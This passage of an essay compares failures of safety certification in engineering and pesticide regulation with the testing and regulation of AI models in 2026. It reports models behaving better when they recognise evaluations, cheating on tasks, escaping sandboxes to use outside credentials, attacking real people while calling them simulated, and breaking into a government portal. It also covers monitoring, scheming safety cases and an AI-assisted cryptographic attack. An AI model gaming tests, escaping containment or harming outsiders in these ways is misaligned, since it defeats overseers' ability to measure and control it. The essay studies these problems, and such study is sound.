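The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it treats as real use and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 96% of test tasks as tests and never mistakes real use for a test, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.18% (0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2%), a bit less than a tenth of the 2% rate in real use.

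Evaluators could instead count only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion. If that left 20 of 500 tests, and the model did nothing wrong in any of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour would still be about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The model might also have recognised some of those 20 as tests without showing it. Some evaluators seem to find this hopeless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

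But this arithmetic depends on the model behaving better when it suspects a test. If it misbehaved in 2% of tasks whether or not it suspected a test, the tests would show 2%, however often it did. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit.

### Experiments that changed what a model believed

Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by raising or suppressing that awareness while keeping the task the same. Some results suggest that it does. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. In those experiments, tests of an aware model would have made it look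 safer than it was.

Other experiments found weaker or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or deleting remarks about a test in the reasoning of open-weight models changed their answers only slightly, if at all. They also cite an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem that adjusted, inside the network, a model's awareness of being tested. This changed behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

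The OpenAI study may explain the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, respect warnings they come across. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The test therefore understated their safety, whereas most people fear that tests overstate it.

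Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change the results, but telling them what it was about changed the results a lot. Success rose when the stated objective was correct and fell when it was wrong. The pattern was similar when the agents guessed the objective themselves. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter runs, they may have ignored the genuine warning because they mistook it for a malicious instruction.

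The real situations matched the test only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found something similar in a different model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than as a test of its limits. A single awareness score would combine these two beliefs, although they push behaviour in opposite directions.

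The newest models may react more strongly to signs of a test than earlier ones did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added one line telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days and was mostly on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, it is close to the pattern that certifiers should fear, in which a model behaves best when it is most obvious that it is being tested.

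### What Anthropic's figures leave open

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to apply such findings to a particular model. The company put models in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and gave them tasks that mostly could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may be far more restrained, or it may be better at recognising this sort of test.

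Anthropic also used signals inside the network to look for cases where awareness of being tested affected a choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge model found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The objection seems fair, because a choice affected by awareness could have been safer, more harmful or merely different.

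Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, but Opus 5.5 reached outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, so awareness alone probably does not explain the whole improvement. However, the scores come from different tests, and Donnelly and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too heavily on internal signals. An estimate for Mythos 5.2 would require an experiment like Hsu and Arnesen's, run on that model and the behaviour in question.

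OpenAI notes that the models with better test scores in its study also tended to do better in real work, so the test was still useful for ranking them even though its scores didn't accurately reflect how well they performed there.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to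 treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

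## How the errors are found

Finding a fault in an accepted test requires evidence from outside that test. The evidence may come from an accident, as with the Comet airliner, or from measuring the product in ordinary use, deliberately attacking it or auditing it for leaks. People have also found errors by reanalysing old data, as happened with a pesticide limit, and by following up an outsider's question, as happened with a New York skyscraper.

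### The study behind a pesticide limit

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that Dow Chemical introduced in the 1960s. It blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to work properly. To set exposure limits for such a chemical, regulators start from the highest dose at which a study found no harmful effect. From 1984 to 1999, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took that dose from an unpublished study that Dow sponsored.

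In 1971 researchers at Albany Medical College gave the insecticide to volunteers in a New York prison, a practice that was common then and is unethical by current standards. Four men took a placebo, and three groups of four took 0.014, 0.03 or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The researchers measured the enzyme in the men's blood twice a week, and a Dow statistician tested whether each group differed from the placebo group. At the highest dose, enzyme activity fell to about a third of its starting level, and the researchers stopped the treatment after nine days. They reported no statistically significant difference at 0.03 milligrams, so they declared that dose free of effects.

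Sheppard, McGrew and Fenske (2020), in *Flawed analysis of an intentional human dosing study*, obtained the report through a freedom-of-information request and repeated the original calculation. They could reproduce the result for 0.03 milligrams only by leaving out eight of the 80 values, which were all the measurements from the second of two days before treatment began. The test looks for change over time, so it depends heavily on these early measurements. Leaving them out raised the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance from 1.2% to 12%, above the usual threshold of 5%. The statistician had kept both days for the other two doses. If he had kept them here too, the highest dose without a detected effect would have been 0.014 milligrams, so the EPA's starting point was more than twice as high as it should have been.

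Sheppard and colleagues used a statistical method published in 1982 to analyse all the groups together and look for a steady decline. They found an effect even at the lowest dose in five of six versions of the analysis, which would mean that the study had found no safe dose. Because each group had four men, the estimate for the lowest dose is rather uncertain.

They call the omission a form of data falsification. Nobody has explained it, and if it was deliberate, the case is partly one of fraud. But the EPA's review should have caught even an honest mistake, and the report had a weakness visible without any recalculation. It stated that enzyme activity in the 0.03 group averaged 70% of its starting level by the end. With so few men, the test could easily miss a real effect, so the search condition was in doubt from the start.

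Some readers did notice the weaknesses. International experts who reviewed the same report in 1972 took 0.014 milligrams as the dose without an effect. In May 1984 an EPA reviewer called the evidence at 0.03 milligrams "equivocal" and recommended treating the study as supplementary. Less than a week later, the same reviewer proposed 0.03 as the basis for regulation without mentioning the weaknesses.

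In 1987 the EPA allowed chlorpyrifos in many household products, including indoor foggers and pet sprays. American poison centres recorded 2,348 accidental exposures of children under six in 1994. Not every exposure causes illness, and nobody knows how many a lower limit would have prevented. A law on children's exposure and a new assessment based on animal data had ended most household uses long before 2020, so the reanalysis came about twenty years too late to protect anyone from this error. The EPA's new board for studies on humans could have reviewed the study in 2009, but according to the University of Washington, Dow formally asked it not to, and it never did.

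### Citicorp Center

The 59-storey Citicorp Center in Manhattan was finished in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower's four columns under the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal braces carried the force of the wind down to the columns. New York's building code required engineers to check the tower only for winds blowing straight at a face.

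*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how LeMessurier came to doubt the tower. In June 1978 a student phoned to say that his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier explained why they were not, then decided to calculate, for a lecture, how wind blowing at a corner would affect the braces. He found that it increased the force in half of them by 40%. This would normally have been harmless, but he had learned a few weeks earlier that his New York office had let the builder bolt the braces together instead of welding them.

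The weight of the building presses each joint together, and the bolts have to resist only the part of the wind's pull that exceeds this pressure. Suppose the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, so that the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, the bolts carry 65, an increase of 160%, which is the increase LeMessurier found. His office had also left out a standard safety margin by classing the braces as trusses instead of columns. He estimated a one-in-16 chance each year of a storm strong enough to bring the tower down. A heavy damper at the top reduced the chance to one in 55, but it needed electricity, which might fail in a storm.

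LeMessurier told the bank and the city about the problem. From August to October, welders worked at night to weld steel plates over more than 200 joints, while officials quietly planned to evacuate the neighbourhood if necessary. The bank said in a press release that its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". A newspaper strike kept most reporters away, and the public did not learn what had happened until 1995.

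Engineers at NIST later questioned whether the tower had needed the repair. The original wind-tunnel data were confidential, so Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross Section*, used data from a model of similar proportions. NIST's *Blown Away* explains that 500 sensors measured the pressure on this model 1,000 times a second, which let the engineers calculate the building's response from moment to moment. Wind blowing straight at a face sheds swirls of air that rock the tower from side to side, straining the braces more than a corner wind did. A tower designed to be safe in face winds would therefore have been safe in corner winds too, whether it was bolted or welded.

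Duthinh then gained access to the original data. *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* (Duthinh, 2020) suggests that the alarm came from how the wind loads were combined. Computers in 1978 could not follow the force in every brace from moment to moment, so engineers had to combine summary figures. LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two full-strength face winds peaking at the same instant, which real gusts do not do. This assumption doubled the calculated force in some braces.

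LeMessurier therefore probably overestimated the danger from corner winds, but the tower may still have been unsafe. NIST's conclusion depends on the braces being strong enough for face winds, which is doubtful if his office had left out a safety margin. Duthinh notes that the current American standard also has designers apply 75% of both face loads together. Under that rule, the worst-placed braces would still carry 50% more load than in a face wind (0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5), although wind-tunnel results are better evidence about a single building than this general simplification. Engineers Ireland reports that some of LeMessurier's close collaborators thought the tower had more defects than the public account revealed.

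The repair was reasonable in any case. Even if LeMessurier's estimate had only a 10% chance of being right, the risk of collapse was about one in 160 a year (0.1 × 1/16), and the work cost between $4 million and $8 million on a building worth $175 million. The secrecy is harder to defend. LeMessurier did not release his internal report or the wind-tunnel tests, so other engineers could not check his reasoning. He also did not try to change the building code, which, if he was right, could have let other engineers make the same mistake.

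### A false alarm about HAWK

Researchers resolved a false alarm about the signature scheme HAWK much faster. On 25 June 2026, a month before Anthropic published its attack, four cryptographers posted a different attack that would have made HAWK easy to break even with much larger keys. They said it relied on four unproven assumptions and that they were not claiming to have broken HAWK.

Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes spending two days programming the attack with the help of AI models. The attack guesses repeatedly until a guess works, so it is fast only if the number of guesses grows slowly with the size of the key. When the size of a toy version doubled from 8 to 16, a number that largely determines how many guesses the attack needs grew about 360-fold, which pointed to a false assumption. The success counts alone showed little. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded,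 and at size 16 none of 51 did, but 51 attempts would usually all fail even at the earlier rate. Saarinen published the finding ten days after the original claim, and the attack's inventors accepted it.

Saarinen needed only the paper, the public specification of HAWK and a computer. The engineers who checked LeMessurier's warning did so 41 years after the repair and had to start with data from another building.

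### The routes compared

Regulators can also find a weak standard by comparing it with a stricter one. EN 1384, a European standard for riding helmets, dates from 1996. In a 2014 *Implementing Decision*, the European Commission ended the standard's special legal status on the grounds that it did not sufficiently cover basic safety requirements and gave less protection than other helmet standards. A 2012 revision had not fixed these problems.

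The years in the table run from the adoption of a practice to the finding that made its error widely known. The table leaves out cases of plain non-conformity, such as faulty privacy code.

| Accepted practice | Condition that failed | Route of discovery | Years from acceptance to discovery | Harm before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure tests of one Comet cabin section | Use | Failure in service | 2 | 56 deaths |
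| Tests of small welded steel joints | Use | Failure in service | 26 | Cracked buildings, no deaths from the cracks |
| Oximeter tests on healthy volunteers | Use | Re-measurement in hospitals | 7 | Missed oxygen shortages, number unknown |
| Assumed pilot response on the 737 MAX | Use | Failure in service | About 2 | 346 deaths |
| European fuel test | Use | Re-measurement on the road | Gradual, as the gap grew | Higher fuel use and emissions than stated |
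| Checking only face winds at Citicorp Center | Use, but disputed | Outsider's question | 8 | None |
| Nitrogen test for milk protein | Measure, exploited by fraud | Failure in service | Unclear | Kidney damage in infants |
| Class 0 for cladding | Measure | Failure in service | 32 or more | 72 deaths |
| EN 1384 for riding helmets | Probably measure | Comparison with other standards | 18 | Unknown |
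| Document checks for personal-care seals | Measure | Laboratory re-measurement | Varies | Unknown |
| Benchmarks for language models | Measure | Review of published papers | Up to 7 | Unknown |
| Privacy figures for shuffled training | Model | Proof, then audit | 8 | None known |
| EPA review of the chlorpyrifos study | Search | Reanalysis of old data | 36 | Children exposed, share due to the error unknown |
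| HAWK's security rating | Search | Search by AI | Under 4 | None, as nobody relied on it |
| Evaluations of Infineon chips | Search | Deliberate attack | 14 | None known |
| Inventors' own tests of AI defences | Search | Deliberate attack | Under 1 in the 2018 study | Unknown |
| Roller tests of Volkswagen diesels | Constancy, by fraud | Re-measurement on the road | About 5 | Excess fumes from up to 11 million cars |
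| Alignment tests of language models | Constancy, size and direction unsettled | Experiments on test awareness | Varies | Unknown |

Each way of finding errors reveals something different. An accident proves that something is wrong but often not what. After the first Comet crash, for example, investigators wrongly suspected fire. Measuring protection again in use shows how far it falls short of the certified level, and nobody has to be hurt first. An attack or audit that finds a flaw can refute a claim, but one that finds nothing settles much less. Reanalysis takes few resources, but it can find only harm that the original researchers recorded, so no recalculation of the prison study could have detected damage to a child's developing brain. An outsider's question can prompt a check even if it contains no evidence, and the one that prompted LeMessurier's check was about the wrong thing.

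The use of AI to find such errors is too new to judge from one case. Leiden University (2026) reports that Daan van Gent, whose work with Ludo Pulles had prepared the attack on HAWK, believes only one modest step was missing. Saarinen also describes an AI-assisted attack on challenge keys for McEliece, an encryption scheme. In a public contest that closed in 2024, the hardest key anyone broke had a nominal rating of 83 bits. The new attack recovered one rated at 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop. The contest's ratings assumed a crude attack, and the result does not threaten the version of McEliece intended for actual use. In both cases, the AI had a precise claim to attack and could easily check whether it had succeeded, whereas a search for weaknesses in cladding would still require physical fire tests.

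All the deaths in the table came from physical products. The errors in cryptography and private training have no known victims, partly because cryptographers attack schemes before people depend on them, but also because a stolen key leaves no physical damage to find. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a security chip than for an aircraft.

Somebody often had good evidence of an error years before it became widely known, as with the oximeters, the cladding and the shuffled training data. Much of the delay came after the first discovery, because the people who could change the practice had not seen the evidence or were not persuaded by it. Hindsight makes their slow response look worse than it was, because people mostly forget the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

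### What speeds discovery

Sheppard and colleagues could find the omission only because the individual measurements had survived for almost fifty years and the law let them request a copy. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) write in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* that study reports from pesticide producers usually stay unpublished. Azvolinsky's *Industry-Funded Pesticide Data Problematic, Study Shows* reports that the three researchers obtained raw data from animal tests of chlorpyrifos and found undisclosed signs of nervous system damage. A *Letter to the editor* defending the tests calls their criticism erroneous and points out that regulators around the world had accepted the study.

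Open data are just as useful for checking claims that a product is harmful. In 2020 the EPA said it could not verify academic findings that chlorpyrifos harms children's development because it could not get the underlying data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Chlorpyrifos Assessment* quotes the agency as having no specific reason to suspect mishandling. Demanding data can therefore delay protection, especially when the records contain private information about children. But the same demand should apply to studies that find a product safe.

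Errors are also easier to find when outsiders can buy the product. The researchers who caught Volkswagen needed only cars, instruments and a road, and NinjaLab studied a login token that anyone can order, so neither needed the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can't practically buy a skyscraper to test, and evaluators of an AI model may get only the access that its developer grants.

Freedom to publish matters because a discovery that stays private protects few people. Britain's unpublished cladding test is the worst example. In December 2025, by contrast, NIST encouraged people to attack the candidates in its signature competition and look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

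Incident reports can reveal problems that tests have missed, but they rarely identify the cause. Of 421 pesticide incidents in one set of American reports from 1966 to 1981, 129 involved chlorpyrifos alone. The EPA knew this by 1986, but the next year it declined to start a special review because it had too little data on how much people absorbed. Regulators also depend on companies to forward the complaints they receive. In 1995 the EPA fined Dow $732,000 for failing to pass on reports of illness.

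An assessor who shares the designer's assumptions tends to overlook the same things. The international experts who chose the lower dose of chlorpyrifos worked from the same report as the EPA. The Irish consumer representative on the riding-helmet committee, who had served since 1997, complained in The Irish Field that some experts were "completely intransigent" about proposed improvements. This is one side of a dispute, but the Commission eventually withdrew its support for the standard. An independent assessor also needs the skill to follow up a doubt and somebody with authority who will listen.

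### From known errors to certificates in general

People wrote about these eighteen cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show that safety certificates are generally unreliable. Eighteen failures would be alarming among 50 accepted practices but rather reassuring among 50,000. Nobody seems to count how many accepted practices work as intended, and engineers seldom publish papers about the ones that do.

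A list of known errors also leaves out the errors that nobody has found, which makes certification look better than it is. There is no reason to expect this bias to cancel the other one. The missing errors also distort estimates of how long flaws take to surface. Suppose half of all flaws take 5 years to surface and the other half take 40. Someone who looks 20 years after a group of practices was adopted will see only the flaws that surfaced in 5 years, and will estimate the average delay at 5 years instead of 22.5.

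For a few groups, the total is known, so a failure rate can be calculated. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists nine signature schemes, and researchers have found attacks that lower the security of at least two, HAWK and SNOVA. Le (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, had already reported an attack on 8 of SNOVA's 11 proposed versions. All nine schemes are candidates still under evaluation, which cryptographers expect to fail more often than finished standards.

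Random re-testing could show what share of certificates overstate protection. An independent body would draw certificates at random from a complete register and measure how well each product protects people in actual use, using a different method from the accepted one. If 15 out of 300 products fell short, the estimated share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If none did, the upper limit would be about 1%, by the rule of three. A list of failures can't provide these estimates, however long it is. Re-testing would also show how large the shortfalls are and how often certificates understate protection, which people rarely investigate.

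Repeating a standard's own tests, as the European helmet campaign did, does not provide such an estimate. The fuel meters in new European cars come closer because they record ordinary driving in cars that nobody chose because they suspected a problem.

The sample must cover many different practices, because testing 300 helmets certified under one standard would reveal almost nothing about other standards. Testing a few products under each of 60 randomly chosen practices would be more informative, but even if all 60 practices proved sound, the share of flawed practices could still be as high as about 5%. Some kinds of protection, such as a cipher's strength or a one-in-a-billion failure rate, are very hard to re-test.

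Two teams that search the same system separately can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%, so its 8 errors are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about 6. This assumes that the searches are independent and that all the errors are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find the same errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the remaining errors too small.

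## Whether certification by accepted practice can work for AI

Hardly anyone certifies advanced AI systems yet, so nobody can tell how often such certificates are wrong. Governments and companies are still deciding what assessors will check, who will pay them and what a pass will mean.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's plan is the closest to helmet certification. Under its AI Act, authorities will presume that an AI system complies with the law if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The presumption applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

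Most of the standards don't exist yet. The European Commission asked for the ones on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first in October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so meeting it would show little about whether a particular system is safe. As with helmets, a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it, and the Commission reviews it first, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October. It refers developers to a code of practice, which does not create the presumption.

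The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates hold even if the standards are late again. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

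In the United States, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers the companies promised: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standard for what the auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

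On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards they will be audited against. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

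A California law signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law requires auditors to register and forbids them to evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

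In November an expert panel advised California to go much further, with state safety standards and compulsory independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations need new legislation.

Congress is considering three main AI proposals but has passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

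### Who should test, and how much an audit can establish

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a private, government-backed body to test AI models, similar to Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. As TechCentral describes the plan, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

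Hassabis would validate the tests before making them compulsory, which nobody did when Class 0 became sufficient for the outside of tall buildings. A run of models that passed and caused no disaster would be weak evidence that the tests were effective, because most models might have caused none anyway. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much, since a company could treat the outcome as a suggestion.

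Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants outside testing but would give the job to a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would not need the companies' consent.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an audit can establish. At level 1, which is about the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

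These levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the AI, so a Level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model was dangerous. Buyers could easily mistake "Level 4" for a safety rating, and a company that advertised the level without saying what the audit found would create the misunderstanding that the levels are supposed to prevent.

### The argument from aviation

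Aviation is the most hopeful precedent. Nobody in 1952 could have written adequate tests for a pressure cabin, and the accepted tests missed faults in early jets. Investigators worked out why aircraft crashed, regulators changed the tests, and flying became very safe. AI certifiers could likewise start with the best tests they have and improve them after each failure, since they could not certify or learn anything if they waited for perfect tests.

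Certification by accepted practice worked in aviation because designs stayed in use long enough for people to learn about them, people saw and reported failures, and society survived each failure. Aircraft also failed one at a time, so the first crash was a warning about the rest. The aviation example supports using this approach for AI only to the extent that the same conditions hold.

### How long a design lasts

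An airliner type can fly for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers on the same type for years. But AI developers replace their models within months. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers also change the software around a model and people change how they use it.

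Suppose a fault appears on average once in two years of use, and the developer replaces the model after four months. The chance that anyone sees the fault in that time is only about 15% (1 − e^(−4/24)). If the next model has the same fault, people get another chance to notice it, but they can't be sure that the next model has it.

Heavy use partly makes up for the short time each AI model is in service. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a once-in-100-million failure should occur about once a day. Lessons about how to test can also carry over to new designs. Regulators who had learned from the Comet could require tank tests of entirely different aircraft, and AI evaluators can keep a better test method when the model changes.

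Evaluators can't assume that a method will keep working on newer models. When peralice told models that a task belonged to a benchmark, Fable 5.1 kept cheating almost as often as before, while Fable 5.2 nearly stopped. An evaluator who concluded from Fable 5.1 that such labels make little difference would have been badly wrong about Fable 5.2.

### Whether anyone sees the failure

A crashed airliner is hard to hide, and its flight recorders help investigators reconstruct what happened. American pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. When an AI system fails, the only record may be on the developer's computers, and the victims may not know an AI system was involved.

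In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Three months is a long time compared with how long a model stays in use, and an earlier warning could have helped other organisations.

Companies have also disclosed incidents voluntarily. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also reported testing incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These reports are useful, but outsiders can't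 tell whether the 19 cases are nearly all of them or a small fraction.

Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A loss of control counts as critical only if it results in death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify unless it meets another part of the definition. The largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so one violation costs them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The state's expert panel wants to broaden the reporting requirement and shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according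 to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Whether people survive it

Fifty-six people died before engineers understood why the Comet's cabin failed, and 346 died before regulators grounded the 737 MAX. After each disaster, investigators still had wreckage to study and a working government to report to. Most AI incidents so far have been much smaller. Australia's prime minister, for example, described the direct effects of the portal breach as minor. Such incidents can serve as near misses, which aviation also learns from.

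However, some of the harms that people most want protection from, such as an engineered pandemic, could be far larger than an air crash, and a society can't plan to learn from the first one. To certify protection against such a harm by learning from failure, assessors would need small failures with the same causes as the large one. They may sometimes get them. For example, if a model leaves its sandbox to finish a harmless task, engineers can repair the sandbox before a model with worse aims uses the same gap. But a model that misbehaved only when it had a good chance of succeeding at something important would produce no small failures to learn from.

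### Whether copies fail together

Aircraft of one type share design faults, so their failures are not fully independent. But different aircraft meet the conditions that trigger a fault at different times. Regulators could have grounded the 737 MAX fleet in the nineteen weeks between its two crashes.

Copies of an AI model are much more alike than aircraft are. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If they fail independently, about 100 fail every week, and engineers soon notice the problem. If they all respond to the same trigger, nothing happens in most weeks, but in about one week in a hundred all 10,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared trigger engineers see no failures until every copy fails.

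Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

A developer can also withdraw a model from everyone at once. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government put export controls on that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both worldwide overnight, TechCentral reports. Few aircraft fleets have been grounded faster. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can't do this, because anyone may have a copy.

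Learning from failure can therefore work for AI harms that are fairly common, easy to notice and limited in size, such as faulty code or bad advice, but it is a poor basis for certifying protection against rare and enormous ones. Even aviation does not rely on learning from failure alone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test aircraft did not crash.

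### Safety cases

Many industries make such decisions using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and some AI companies now include it in their safety policies.

A developer who relies on a fixed test only has to show a pass, because someone else has already decided why passing matters, while a developer who writes a safety case has to explain why it matters. For Grenfell Tower's cladding, that would have meant explaining why a test designed mainly for the inside of rooms was good enough for the outside of a tower, which seems hard to do honestly.

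Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. One branch of the argument is that a scheming model would need both awareness of its own situation and an ability to hide its actions that matched the best humans. The other, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. If both branches are sound, the conclusion follows, and anyone who doubts it knows which steps to examine.

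### The loss of a Nimrod

A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without properly checking it.

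Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people who wrote the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already held. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

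### Assurance engineers against AI researchers

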